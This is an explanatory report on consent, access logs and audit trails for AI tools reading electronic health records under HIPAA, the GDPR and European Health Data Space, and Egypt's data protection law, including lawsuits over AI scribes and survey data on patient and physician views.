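# Consent, access logs and audit trails for AI in electronic health records

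## How AI systems use patient records and which laws apply

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's care, or the software that holds it. Hospitals now let artificial intelligence (AI) systems read these records to summarise charts, draft notes, raise alarms and train new models. Health privacy law determines which of these uses need the patient's consent and which are allowed on another legal basis. Most of the evidence of whether a hospital followed the law is in logs. An access log records who or what opened which patient's data, and when. An audit trail also records changes, exports and permissions, all in chronological order, so that an investigator can reconstruct events.

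*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) reports that by May 2025 at least 377 health systems and providers in the United States had piloted or adopted 70 generative AI tools from 49 companies. It also cites a survey across 109 countries in which 48% of clinicians reported using AI at work. The US count combines pilots with full adoption, so it is better evidence of how many health systems and providers have tried these tools than of how much they rely on them.

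### What a record holds

The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) lists what an EHR usually contains: medical history, diagnoses and treatment, medications, allergies, vaccinations, radiology images and laboratory results. The family doctor, the hospital and the pharmacy each keep only part of this, and data from wearable devices and wellness apps can also end up in the record, as Raj (2026) points out in *Understanding the European Health Data Space*.

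Much of the patient record is free text. Januário (2026), in *Level of Practice and Alignment With the European Electronic Health Record Exchange*, surveyed European health organisations about the data fields in a planned common format. Respondents held 46% of the patient summary fields in structured form, 35% of those for laboratory reports and 28% of those for hospital discharge reports. The rest were unstructured or missing. The survey had 30 valid responses, so these percentages are rough. Even coded data differ between countries. For diabetes care, Hungary used 57 laboratory codes and Portugal used 26, with 14 in common.

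Language models are appealing largely because they can work with text that older software could not parse, such as discharge letters. But this text also makes privacy harder to protect, because a hospital can hide a field from the model far more easily than a sentence within a note. A note about a broken wrist, for example, may also mention an abortion or a psychiatric admission.

### Four ways AI touches the record

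In the simplest use, an AI system reads one patient's chart to help treat that patient. A doctor opens the record, and the system summarises it for the doctor, who already had a reason to read it.

AI software can also record a consultation, transcribe it and draft an entry in the patient's record for the clinician to correct and sign. The recording may contain remarks the doctor would never have written down and the voices of relatives who came along.

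Some models scan every patient on a ward or in a hospital system, without anyone requesting it, and flag those at risk. At the University Hospital of Bern, Noori and colleagues logged each run of a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care. Over 114 days it produced 223,840 log records for 212 patients, or more than a thousand runs per patient, far more often than a doctor would open a chart. Scans also extend beyond hospitalized patients. A model in New York that predicts which patients will miss their appointments covered 791,319 people.

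Finally, a developer can train a model on many patients' records. This is a secondary use, meaning one for a purpose other than the patient's own care. Those patients may not benefit from the model, and it can stay in use long after the developer has deleted its copy of the data.

One purchase can involve several of these uses. Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant from a supplier. When a doctor opens a chart, the assistant writes a summary. It also checks every inpatient in the background for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and warns the nurse when the risk looks high. The assistant runs on the supplier's servers, so both jobs send patient data outside the hospital. A year later, the supplier asks to use the hospital's past records to train the next version, which it would sell to all its customers.

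### Whom the three laws bind

If the hospital is in Ohio, the main privacy law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). HIPAA applies to "covered entities", which are health insurers, clearinghouses (firms that convert billing data between formats) and providers that send claims or similar transactions electronically. It also applies to their "business associates", the contractors that handle patient data for them. So the hospital is a covered entity and the supplier is its business associate. The law protects identifiable health information held by either, which is called protected health information (PHI).

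The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the detailed HIPAA rules. Its Privacy Rule governs uses and disclosures of PHI in any form, including paper and speech. The Security Rule covers only electronic PHI and requires administrative, physical and technical safeguards. In January 2025, HHS proposed tightening the Security Rule. HHS's *The Security Rule* still listed the changes as a proposal in March 2026, so the older requirements still applied. The department's Office for Civil Rights enforces both rules. State attorneys general can also sue, and the Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself.

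HIPAA attaches to the holder of the data, and this leaves a gap that surprises people. If a patient downloads a chart and pastes it into a consumer chatbot, the chatbot company is normally neither a covered entity nor a business associate, and HIPAA does not apply to what it does next. (Consumer protection law and state privacy laws may.)

If the hospital were in Lyon, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whoever holds it, with exceptions such as purely household use. It therefore also applies to the chatbot company if the company is established in the EU, offers its service to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Health data are a special category, which organisations may process only under one of the exceptions listed in the regulation. Each member state has its own supervisory authority,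 which can fine organisations that break the rules up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Patients can also claim compensation in court.

The GDPR divides responsibility between the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. An organisation's role depends on what it does with the data. An AI supplier that summarises charts on a hospital's instructions is a processor, but if it decides to use those charts to train its own product, it becomes a controller for that purpose and has to justify the use itself.

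In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would not always count as personal merely because they could identify someone. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states' governments rejected that change in the negotiating position they announced in October 2026, but they also want new safeguards that would let developers use sensitive data to train AI. Parliament had not yet settled its own position then, so the existing definition still applies.

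In Cairo the hospital comes under Egypt's Law 151 of 2020, the Personal Data Protection Law. Its terms are similar to the GDPR's, including "controller" and "processor", but it adds a "holder", anyone who possesses the data. The law covers personal data processed wholly or partly by electronic means, so it excludes a clinic's purely paper files. It classes health data as "sensitive". It protects Egyptians and foreigners living in Egypt, and in some cases applies to conduct abroad. The Personal Data Protection Centre, a public authority under the communications minister, enforces the law alongside the criminal courts, which can imprison people who handle sensitive data unlawfully. The government issued the executive regulations only in November 2025.

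| | HIPAA (United States) | GDPR (European Union) | Law 151 of 2020 (Egypt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital | Covered entity | Controller | Controller |
| The supplier, working for the hospital | Business associate | Processor | Processor |
| Data covered | Protected health information, in any form; the Security Rule covers electronic PHI only | Personal data in electronic form or in organised files; health data are a special category | Personal data in electronic processing; health data are sensitive data |
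| The patient's permission | Authorization, for uses that the rules do not otherwise allow | Consent, one of several legal bases | Written consent for sensitive data, alongside a licence for the organisation |
| Data outside the law | De-identified data, which meet HIPAA's own test | Anonymous data; pseudonymised data, which someone can still link back to the person through a code, generally stay inside | Data that cannot identify a person directly or indirectly |
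| Main enforcer | HHS Office for Civil Rights | National supervisory authorities | Personal Data Protection Centre |

The rows in the table are only roughly equivalent. An American authorization and a European consent both give a patient's permission, but hospitals need them in different situations because each law has its own list of things a hospital may do without asking. Laws other than these three can also apply. Medical-device rules may well cover the sepsis alarm, and in Europe the EU's AI Act may too.

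### What the European Health Data Space adds

The Lyon hospital must also prepare for Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space (EHDS), a common framework for exchanging and reusing electronic health data across the EU. The regulation supplements the GDPR, so anyone who uses an identifiable record under the EHDS must still comply with the GDPR.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (2026) divides the regulation into three main parts. One covers primary use, which means using health data for care. It gives patients new rights, including the right to see their data online immediately, restrict access to parts of it and find out who has viewed it. Another part sets product rules for makers of EHR software, who must include one component that exchanges data in a common European format and another that logs access.

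The third part covers secondary use. Hospitals and other holders will have to make data available to applicants who obtain a permit from a public office called the health data access body. Permitted purposes include scientific research that trains, tests or evaluates algorithms, including AI systems. The European Union regulation forbids permit holders from using the data for advertising or to set someone's insurance premiums.

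The EHDS gives the supplier in Lyon a second route to its training data. The supplier can apply for a permit, which could cover the records of many hospitals, but its purpose must fall within the statutory list and patients will have a right to opt out. It can also still ask the hospital directly and justify its use of the records under the GDPR, because the EHDS does not affect private agreements on secondary use.

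The regulation entered into force on 25 March 2025, but its duties arrive in stages:

- On 26 March 2027 the regulation begins to apply in general. By then governments must have named their digital health authorities and health data access bodies, and the Commission must have laid down the common format.
- On 26 March 2029 the patients' rights and the product rules begin for patient summaries, electronic prescriptions and records of dispensed medicines. Most of the secondary-use part begins on the same day, including for data from EHRs.
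- On 26 March 2031 medical images, test results and discharge reports follow. Secondary use extends to further kinds of data, such as genetic data and data from clinical trials.
- On 26 March 2035 countries outside the EU gain the possibility of joining the cross-border network for secondary use.

The sepsis alarm depends heavily on laboratory results. Because the start dates are staggered, on a plain reading a developer could get a permit from March 2029 to train on those results, while the patient's new right to learn who has opened them starts two years later.

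These dates appear to be unchanged. The European Commission repeated them in March 2026, and its later measures are consistent with them. In September 2026 it adopted an implementing regulation on MyHealth@EU, the network that carries records between countries for treatment. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2083 av 18. september 2026 om MyHealth@EU* (2026) reproduces part of the regulation. The rules on digital identity for cross-border records become binding on 26 March 2029, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa aprueba el uso de la identidad digital para unificar los historiales* (2026). A delay is still possible. The Commission must report every year on whether the timetable is feasible, and Januário found gaps in discharge and laboratory reports, which are categories due in 2031.

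### Three questions for any use

Whichever country the hospital is in, its lawyers face the same three questions about the assistant, the first being whether it may use the data at all. For the summaries and the sepsis alarm, the Ohio hospital can generally rely on HIPAA's permission to use records for treatment, and the Lyon hospital will usually have a legal basis other than consent. The Cairo hospital has to consider written consent and a licence from the start. The supplier's request to use records for training is harder to justify in all three places, because the training isn't part of caring for the patients whose records would be used.

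Privacy law can limit how much of a patient's record an AI assistant may access. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" rule limits a use or disclosure to the information needed for its purpose, but it has exceptions, including disclosure for treatment. The GDPR's general principle of data minimisation has no exception for treatment. An assistant summarising a record for a wrist operation, for example, may not need the psychiatric notes. A sepsis alarm raises a different difficulty because it works only if it checks every patient's data.

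Noori and colleagues observe that ordinary EHR audit logs record time-stamped activity in the record system but do not capture the use of AI models. A hospital might find that an AI assistant's account opened four hundred charts overnight but be unable to tell which version of the model ran or what it told the nurse.

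## Consent and the other legal grounds for using a record in care

"Consent" can mean four different things in a hospital, and obtaining one does not give the hospital the others. One is consent to treatment, which covers what a surgeon may do to a patient's body. Before an operation on a broken wrist, for example, the surgeon explains the risks and the alternatives, and the patient signs a form agreeing to the operation.

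A patient can also consent to a use of data. In both Ohio and Lyon, the hospital would need permission to give the patient's name and diagnosis to a company that advertises wrist braces. Consent to being recorded is separate. Some American states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it, even though the surgeon could lawfully write down the same words and keep them in the chart. Sometimes the patient has only a legal right to opt out, so the hospital may go ahead unless the patient objects. The EHDS takes this approach to secondary use.

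Notice differs from all of these because it gives the patient no choice. A leaflet may tell patients that the hospital uses AI, but the hospital will use it whether or not they read the leaflet.

### Treatment, payment and operations under HIPAA

The Ohio hospital does not need a patient's signature for most of its uses of a record. Under 45 CFR 164.506, a covered entity may use and disclose PHI for treatment, payment and health care operations. Treatment means providing, coordinating or managing care, including consultations and referrals between providers. Payment includes billing and an insurer's decisions about coverage. Operations are the work of running the institution, such as quality reviews, staff training, audits and business planning. A hospital may ask patients to consent to these uses, but HIPAA does not require it to.

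The Privacy Rule that HHS published in December 2000 was stricter. It required doctors and hospitals to get written consent before using records for these purposes. HHS dropped the requirement in August 2002, before most organisations had to comply, because it would have held up ordinary care. A pharmacist could not have filled a phoned-in prescription until the patient came in and signed, and a hospital could not have prepared for a referred patient it had never met. The 2000 version also let providers turn away patients who refused to sign, so the signature would have given patients little choice.

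Authorization, under 45 CFR 164.508, is for uses that no other part of the rule permits. The regulation specifically requires it for most marketing, for selling PHI and for most uses of psychotherapy notes. The form must describe the information, identify who will release and receive it, state the purpose and an expiry date or event, and explain how to revoke it. A provider generally cannot make treatment depend on signing. (Psychotherapy notes are a therapist's notes of a counselling session, kept apart from the rest of the record. If an AI tool drafts a note of the session and the therapist files it in the ordinary chart, this special protection does not apply to it.)

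Addiction treatment records are an exception to the general permission. Under a separate federal regulation, 42 CFR Part 2, specialised treatment programmes usually need the patient's written consent before sharing them, even for treatment. A single consent can now cover all future uses for treatment, payment and healthcare operations. The updated requirements took effect in February 2026, and the Office for Civil Rights expects to begin enforcing them soon, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026). An AI assistant that reads whole charts may therefore read some records that the hospital holds only because the patient agreed to share them.

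The Ohio hospital's use of records to produce chart summaries counts as treatment. So does its use of them for the sepsis alarm, since the hospital is caring for every patient the alarm checks. Its later review of how often the alarm was right counts as operations. The hospital may send the supplier data for these purposes if a contract binds the supplier as a business associate. The supplier's plan to train its next version does not fit easily under treatment, payment or operations.

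A patient who objects can ask the hospital to restrict how it uses the record. The hospital can nearly always refuse. The main exception is that it must agree not to tell the patient's insurer about a treatment if the patient has paid for it in full.

Patients get a notice of privacy practices, and for two decades American clinics have asked them to sign a form confirming they received it. A patient could easily mistake that signature for consent. The notice has had to describe the ways the hospital uses records, with examples, but not the software involved. Lawyers at Morgan Lewis recommend going further with AI, so that patients understand whether a system is recording them, what happens to the data and how long it is kept.

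### Two tests under the GDPR

The Lyon hospital has to satisfy two articles of the GDPR. Article 6 lists six legal bases for using any personal data: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and the legitimate interests of the organisation or a third party. Article 9 prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

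Explicit consent is one of the ten exceptions in Article 9(2) of the GDPR, but hospitals usually rely on Article 9(2)(h), which covers preventive medicine, diagnosis, treatment and the management of health services. The use must rest on EU or national law or on a contract with a health professional, and the people handling the data must be under a duty of secrecy. A public hospital would typically pair this exception with the public-interest basis in Article 6. Member states can add conditions for health data, so a hospital in France must also check French law.

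Consent suits care badly because the GDPR sets a high standard for it. The patient must give it freely and can withdraw it at any time. Someone who needs an operation is hardly free to refuse the record-keeping that comes with it. And if the patient withdrew consent halfway through treatment, the hospital would lose its basis for using data that it needs to treat the patient safely. (Egyptian law starts from the opposite position and requires written consent for health data.)

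Both of the Lyon assistant's jobs can rest on the same legal grounds as the rest of the patient's care. The supplier needs no legal basis of its own as long as it remains a processor. The hospital must still tell patients why it uses their data, on what legal basis, and what kinds of organisation receive it. If it relies on the public-interest basis, patients can also object under Article 21, and the hospital must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds for continuing. This right is stronger than the American patient's right to ask.

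Explicit consent could become relevant again if the sepsis alarm in effect made the decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. When such a decision uses health data, the hospital needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. An alarm that sends a nurse to examine the patient seems to leave the decision with the nurse. However, in the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on the score. A patient's lawyer could argue the same about an alarm that staff almost always follow.

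### AI scribes and recording laws

An AI scribe is software that drafts notes from a consultation. Unlike a chart summary, it captures a conversation that is not yet in the record, and laws on recording apply to that step. HIPAA does not override stricter state privacy laws, so using a scribe can count as "treatment" under HIPAA and still break state law.

Federal wiretapping law and Ohio law generally allow a recording if one person in the conversation agrees, and that person can be the doctor. The federal exception doesn't apply if the recording is made to commit a crime or a civil wrong, so plaintiffs can still challenge a recording the doctor agreed to. California requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree.

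In late 2025 a patient named Jose Saucedo sued Sharp HealthCare, a hospital group in San Diego, in a proposed class action. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the allegations. Sharp began using a scribe from Abridge in April 2025. Saucedo had an appointment in July and learned that it had been recorded only when he read the notes afterwards. According to the complaint, the clinic apologised and said that the audio might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month. Saucedo estimates in the complaint that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. He is seeking damages, corrected records and an order against using the tool without proper consent.

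The suit cites a provision of the state penal code that allows $5,000 per violation, ArcaMax reported. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million. Sharp has declined to comment on the litigation. No court appears to have decided the claims, and the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed the case among recent class actions in May 2026.

Saucedo also alleges that the tool automatically wrote into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented". If so, the entry is no evidence of consent, because the software would have written it whether or not anyone had asked. A useful consent record would show who asked the patient, when, and what the patient answered. The audio might show whether the patient agreed, but the supplier may delete it within weeks.

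A patient may also have trouble getting the audio. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports on *Raphael v. Mantei*, in which a patient in Washington State asked for the scribe's recording of a telehealth visit. On 7 August 2026 the trial court ruled that the clinic could withhold it. State law exempts information that a provider keeps solely for administrative purposes, and the court held that helping a doctor write a note was such a purpose. Medical associations had argued that the audio was no different from dictation. That comparison is weak in one respect, because the scribe, unlike dictation, also captures the patient's words. The ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. Because it concerned a request under a records statute, it also does not settle whether a patient suing over consent could obtain the audio as evidence.

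Several similar suits followed the one against Sharp:

- In April 2026 three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California. Their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) alleges that the two organisations used an AI scribe to record visits and sent the conversations to outside systems without informed consent. The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the suit attacks the recording itself as well as the later use of the data. Abridge supplied this scribe too, and its website offers clinicians scripts for asking permission, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*.
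- In Pennsylvania a class action alleges that health-care providers' use of AI breaks the state's wiretapping law, as O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reported in November.
- The parent of two patients sued Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports the claim that Abridge used the recordings to improve its products and that the hospital failed to get proper consent from parents for this. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

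What the supplier may do with a recording can affect whether making the recording was lawful. In a California case, Eliza Taylor phoned in an order to a Domino's restaurant, and the call allegedly went through an AI company, ConverseNow, without Taylor's knowledge. The court had to consider whether ConverseNow was merely the restaurant's tool or a third party listening in. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025), the court looked at what the company was capable of doing with the calls and let the claims proceed. Taylor had alleged that ConverseNow used the calls to improve its own AI. A hospital that lets its AI scribe supplier do the same could face this argument, although no court seems to have applied it to a scribe yet.

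A patient's consent is less informed when the clinician asking for it cannot explain how the recording will be handled. Mental health clinicians at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, must get consent before they use Abridge to record a visit. Several told reporters that the request doesn't cover where recordings go, how long they are kept or who can hear them, according to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026). They said Kaiser had not given them this information, even when they asked. One of them, Ilana Marcucci-Morris, said managers answered such questions only with assurances that Kaiser complies with the law. Kaiser has said that it reviewed the technology carefully and that patients and doctors received it well. These accounts come from a handful of clinicians, one of them on a union bargaining committee, so they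 cannot show how common the problem is across Kaiser.

### Laws that require notice of AI

The physician Ashoo (2026) observes in *Disclosure Without Control* that no federal law requires American providers to tell patients about every use of AI in their care. Some states have added their own duties, and the Texas and California laws apply in different circumstances.

The Texas statute applies whenever a provider uses an AI system "in relation to health care service or treatment". On its face, that wording covers chart summaries and sepsis alarms as well as AI scribes. The provider must tell the patient about this use by the date of the first service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, but the statute does not give the patient a right to refuse.

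California's AB 3030 is narrower. It applies to messages written by generative AI that a provider sends to patients about their clinical information. The assistant's summary goes to a doctor, so the law does not cover it. The law also requires no notice if a licensed professional reads and reviews the message first, so most patients would not learn that AI had drafted a reply to their question if a doctor checked it before sending.

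The California exception makes sense if the main danger is a wrong answer that nobody catches. It does nothing for patients who object to sharing their information with a supplier, because the supplier's system has already processed it by the time the doctor reviews the draft.

### What patients and doctors report

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 16% said that, to the best of their knowledge, a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure. Among those who said yes, only 22% felt they understood very or extremely well how the provider had used it.

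The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* reports that 81% of physicians use AI in their practices. In the full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of the physicians who answered the question used at least one of 17 listed applications. The 81% also includes the 9% who were unsure which applications their practice offered, so the press release overstates use.

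Pew asked people about their own care, while the physicians' survey asked about a whole practice, so the results do not show that doctors are hiding AI from most of their patients. A doctor who uses AI only to summarise medical research, the most common application at 39%, counts as a user. Only 28% used AI to summarise charts. Neither survey measured how many visits involve AI. The 46% who did not know are better evidence of a problem, because they show directly that many patients could not object to AI even if they wanted to.

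| Task | US adults who say a provider should tell them if AI does it |
|---|---|
| Analyse medical scans | 81% |
| Make a diagnosis | 81% |
| Explain laboratory results | 80% |
| Take notes during an appointment | 72% |
| Order prescription refills | 64% |
| Schedule an appointment | 56% |

Pew's respondents clearly want notice. Whether they want a veto is harder to say. Some 63% would like more say over the use of AI in their care, and 53% think they have little or none now, but "more say" could mean anything from a conversation to a right of refusal. Physicians care less about either. The American Medical Association asked them to rank seven regulatory measures by how much each would increase their trust in AI and their willingness to adopt it. Consent requirements came sixth and disclosure requirements last. (That does not mean that they oppose such rules, only that other measures, above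 all clear rules on liability, would reassure them more.)

### Whether hospitals should ask anyway

A hospital can ask permission even where the law does not make it. The argument that it should goes roughly like this:

1. Patients are entitled to decide about the parts of their care that a reasonable person would care about, including who receives their confidences.
2. Some uses of AI are of this kind, because they send private information to another company or influence a diagnosis.
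3. Patients often do not know about these uses, so their agreement to treatment does not cover them.
4. If clinicians asked, patients could refuse and still get their care.
5. So clinicians should ask before they use AI in these ways.

The opening premise is the familiar principle behind consent to surgery, and the Pew figures support the claim about what patients know. Most of the disagreement is about which uses of AI matter enough to require consent and whether patients could refuse in practice.

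Clinicians have long used software without asking patients for consent, including the computer readings of heart tracings, risk calculators and drug-interaction alerts that Ashoo mentions. If patients never had to approve those, it is hard to see why they should have to approve a tool because it is called "AI". A defender of consent can answer that an AI scribe sends an entire private conversation to an outside company, which a risk calculator does not. This is a good answer, but it makes the need for consent depend on where the data goes, so an AI tool that runs inside the hospital and affects little would not need consent.

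In a passage Ashoo quotes from the medical journal *JAMA*, Michelle Mello and colleagues base the duty to notify patients on how serious the physical risk is and whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to act on what they learn. This test works well for a model that helps diagnose cancer, but less well for a scribe in a therapy session, where the main danger is to privacy and the physical risk may be slight.

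Another objection is that patients would face too many consent requests to read any of them. The intensive-care model in Bern ran more than a thousand times per patient, so nobody could ask before each run. Even one form for each tool would soon become a routine signature at the front desk. Hospitals could make fewer requests by asking once for each kind of use, and only where data go somewhere patients would not expect or where the tool could seriously affect their treatment. They could notify patients of other uses without asking for consent. This would address most of the objection, although patients may not remember months later what they agreed to.

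Patients may also not feel free to refuse. They may be in pain, fear annoying the doctor, or live near only one hospital. This is why the GDPR discourages relying on consent in such settings, and why a signature should never be the only protection. Asking is still useful. If a patient declines an AI scribe, the doctor can switch it off and type the notes, so the patient loses little by refusing. The doctor can make refusing easier by explaining this when asking.

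The sepsis alarm is the hardest case for requiring consent to every use of a record. A patient who opted out would lose a warning that might save their life, and staff would need another way to watch for sepsis in patients who had refused. A hospital that cannot offer a safe alternative should not present the alarm as optional. Clear notice, limits on what the supplier may do with the data and regular checks on the alarm's accuracy would protect patients better than a consent form.

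Hospitals could abuse this reasoning, though. If managers shortened every appointment on the assumption that all doctors use a scribe, care would depend on the tool only because of that decision. Marcucci-Morris described pressure in this direction at Kaiser, where she said managers often recommend Abridge to clinicians who fall behind with their notes. A hospital that makes itself dependent on a scribe still owes patients the choice, and should leave doctors enough time to write the notes themselves when a patient says no.

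## Egypt's requirement of written consent and a licence

Article 12 of Egypt's Law 151 of 2020 prohibits controllers and processors from collecting, storing, transferring or processing sensitive data without a licence from the Personal Data Protection Centre. They must also get the person's explicit written consent, except where a law expressly permits otherwise. Health data are sensitive, so both conditions apply to ordinary patient records at a hospital in Cairo, even if no AI system reads them. The hospitals in Ohio and Lyon need to meet neither condition for routine care.

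The law took effect on 17 October 2020, according to the Library of Congress' *Egypt* (2020). However, organisations could not fully use the licensing system until the communications minister issued executive regulations in Decree 816 of 2025. Andersen's *Law No. 151 of 2020* (2026) is an unofficial English translation of both texts. Only the Arabic is authoritative, and law firms' summaries of a few provisions conflict.

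### When the hospital can do without a signature

A hospital would be unwise to rely on its contract to treat a patient as grounds for processing the patient's record without written consent. Article 6 of the law lists a contract among the general grounds for processing personal data, along with consent and a legal obligation. But Article 12 allows an exception for sensitive data only where a law expressly permits it. If every ground in Article 6 counted as express permission, written consent would rarely be needed. Neither article mentions medical treatment or saving a life. Article 15 mentions both, but only as circumstances in which data may be sent to a country with weaker protection.

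The regulations probably don't create another exception to the written consent requirement. Article 2 treats giving data to obtain a legitimate service as consent to its use for that service, which would cover most people who visit a clinic. But Article 14 repeats the requirement of explicit written consent to the use of sensitive data, and a minister's regulation could not normally relax a rule in a statute.

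The law does not apply to data that an organisation processes to carry out another law, such as the infectious disease reports that doctors must send to the health authorities. If a statute obliges a doctor to keep a medical file, the hospital could argue that this exclusion covers the file too. That argument would be harder to make for an AI summary that no statute requires. The law also excludes data held by national security authorities, which include the defence and interior ministries. Both ministries run hospitals, so patients there may have none of these protections.

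Where the hospital does need consent, a line on the admission form will probably not be enough. According to the law firm Kennedys' *Egypt’s Personal Data Protection Law*, the Centre's guidelines call for a consent request primarily in Arabic, separate from privacy notices and general terms. The patient can sign on paper or electronically and can withdraw consent later. The law does not specify how a hospital should continue treating someone who has withdrawn consent to the use of their record.

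All data about children are sensitive, and a parent or guardian must consent. For children under 15, the regulations require the guardian's written consent to state how long it lasts. The rule for older teenagers is less clear. In Andersen's translation, either the teenager or the guardian may submit the consent form, but the guardian must still give the consent. The law firm Al Tamimi & Company reads the same article as letting the child consent in some circumstances. The difference would matter to a sixteen-year-old who wants to see a psychiatrist without telling a parent.

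The law backs these rules with criminal penalties, in Egyptian pounds (EGP):

| Offence | Article of the law | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Handling sensitive data without consent or outside the cases the law allows | 41 | At least three months in prison, a fine of EGP 500,000 to 5 million, or both |
| Breaking the rules on transfers abroad | 42 | The same |
| Breaking the rules on licences and permits | 45 | A fine of EGP 500,000 to 5 million |
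| Neglecting the duties of a controller or processor, including record-keeping and breach notice | 38 | A fine of EGP 300,000 to 3 million |

A manager faces the same penalties as the organisation if they knew of the violation and their own neglect of duty contributed to it. Penalties double for repeat offenders. The accused can settle most of these cases. A hospital that had processed records without consent could settle for EGP 250,000, half the minimum fine, before the criminal case began if the patient agreed and the Centre approved.

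### What Decree 816 added

The regulations set out two kinds of permission. A licence lasts three years and is for organisations. A permit lasts up to a year, covers a specific and temporary purpose, and is the only kind open to individuals, including a doctor who practises alone. Applicants must describe their data, security measures, computer infrastructure and method of obtaining consent.

Licence fees depend on how many personal data records an organisation has. An organisation with up to 100,000 records pays nothing, one with a million pays EGP 1,000 a year, and one with more than five million pays EGP 666,666 a year. An organisation that is only a controller or only a processor pays half. Neither the law nor the regulations define a "record". If it means one patient, a hospital with 800,000 patients would pay EGP 400 a year as a controller. If each laboratory result counts separately,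 the same hospital could easily have more than five million records and owe EGP 333,333 a year.

Each organisation also needs a data protection officer, who must pass the Centre's examination and appear on its register. The officer monitors security, deals with patients' requests and sends the Centre an annual report. One officer can serve several organisations if they and the Centre agree and there is no conflict of interest.

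Hospitals and suppliers must report a breach to the Centre within 72 hours of learning about it, and tell the affected patients within three working days after that. Any unauthorised access counts as a breach. Kennedys point out that, unlike under the GDPR, the duty does not depend on the risk to the person. A nurse who looked up a neighbour's chart out of curiosity would have to be reported. Al Tamimi & Company say that breaches of sensitive data require immediate notice, but in Andersen's translation the law requires this only for breaches that concern national security.

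To send data abroad, an organisation needs the consent of the people concerned and a further licence or permit that names each destination country. The Centre decides which countries protect data adequately. The law's definition of a cross-border flow includes displaying or retrieving data from abroad, so a supplier that kept its servers in Cairo would still need permission if its engineers in another country could view the records.

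### Whether the hospital must log access

Several provisions require records, but none requires a log of each time a person or an AI system reads a patient's data. Under Article 4 of the law, the controller keeps a register of the categories of data it holds, whom it discloses them to, on what legal grounds and for how long. The processor keeps a similar register of its work for the controller. The regulations also require records of each consent, with its date and scope, and of each patient's request to amend or erase data. They require the processor to record the date and time of each erasure.

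The Cairo hospital's register would therefore show that a supplier receives laboratory results for a sepsis alarm, but it would not have to record each time the alarm read a particular patient's results. A patient's lawyer could argue that Article 4 imposes a wider duty, though the argument looks weak because the rest of the register consists of general descriptions. Article 4 covers parties to whom the hospital makes data "available", which the law defines to include access and display. On the lawyer's reading, the hospital would need an entry for every nurse who opens a chart.

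The duties to prevent unauthorised access and report breaches are a better basis for requiring access logs. A breach report must state when the breach happened and give the Centre enough detail to estimate how much data it affected, which would be hard without an access log. But the 72-hour reporting period begins only when the hospital learns of the breach, and a hospital that keeps no logs may never learn of it. The Centre can expressly require access logs through its security standards, which the regulations oblige hospitals to follow.

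### After the grace period

The law gave organisations one year from the issue of the regulations to comply. The minister's decree appeared in the official gazette on 1 November 2025. Clyde & Co's *Egypt regulatory update on data privacy* (2026) gives 31 October 2026 as the date of full enforcement. *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), by Masaar, an Egyptian group of lawyers and technologists who work on digital rights, gives 1 November as the deadline. The dates differ only because the sources count the year differently. In practice, organisations had less than a year, because the decree did not circulate publicly until December 2025, according to Access Partnership's *Egypt Finalises Executive Regulations to the Personal Data Protection Law (PDPL)* (2026).

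The government does not appear to have extended the period. Masaar's *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026) still gave 1 November as the end date ten days after it had passed. There also seem to be no reliable reports of prosecutions or suspended licences since then.

Before the deadline, the Centre mainly issued guidance. It released guidelines on licences and permits on 26 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Personal Data Protection Center released Licences and Permits Guidelines*, 2026), and others on subjects such as consent and privacy notices. At a panel discussion summarised on the legal website Mondaq, the Centre acknowledged that organisations were having trouble appointing data protection officers. The panel stressed that organisations would have to show "substantive and good faith compliance" once the grace period ended. If the Centre takes the same view, it may be patient with hospitals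 that have applied for a licence and are still waiting, though the panel's remark does not protect them from prosecution.

The time limit for a decision is unclear. Masaar found that the law gives the Centre 90 days to decide a complete application, while the regulations give it 90 working days, or about 18 weeks, to decide one from an organisation. If the longer limit applies, a hospital that completed its application after late June 2026 could have reached the deadline without an answer. Under both texts, an application that the Centre does not answer in time counts as refused. A hospital with good security could therefore be refused only because the Centre was busy, and it would not know exactly when it could begin to challenge the refusal.

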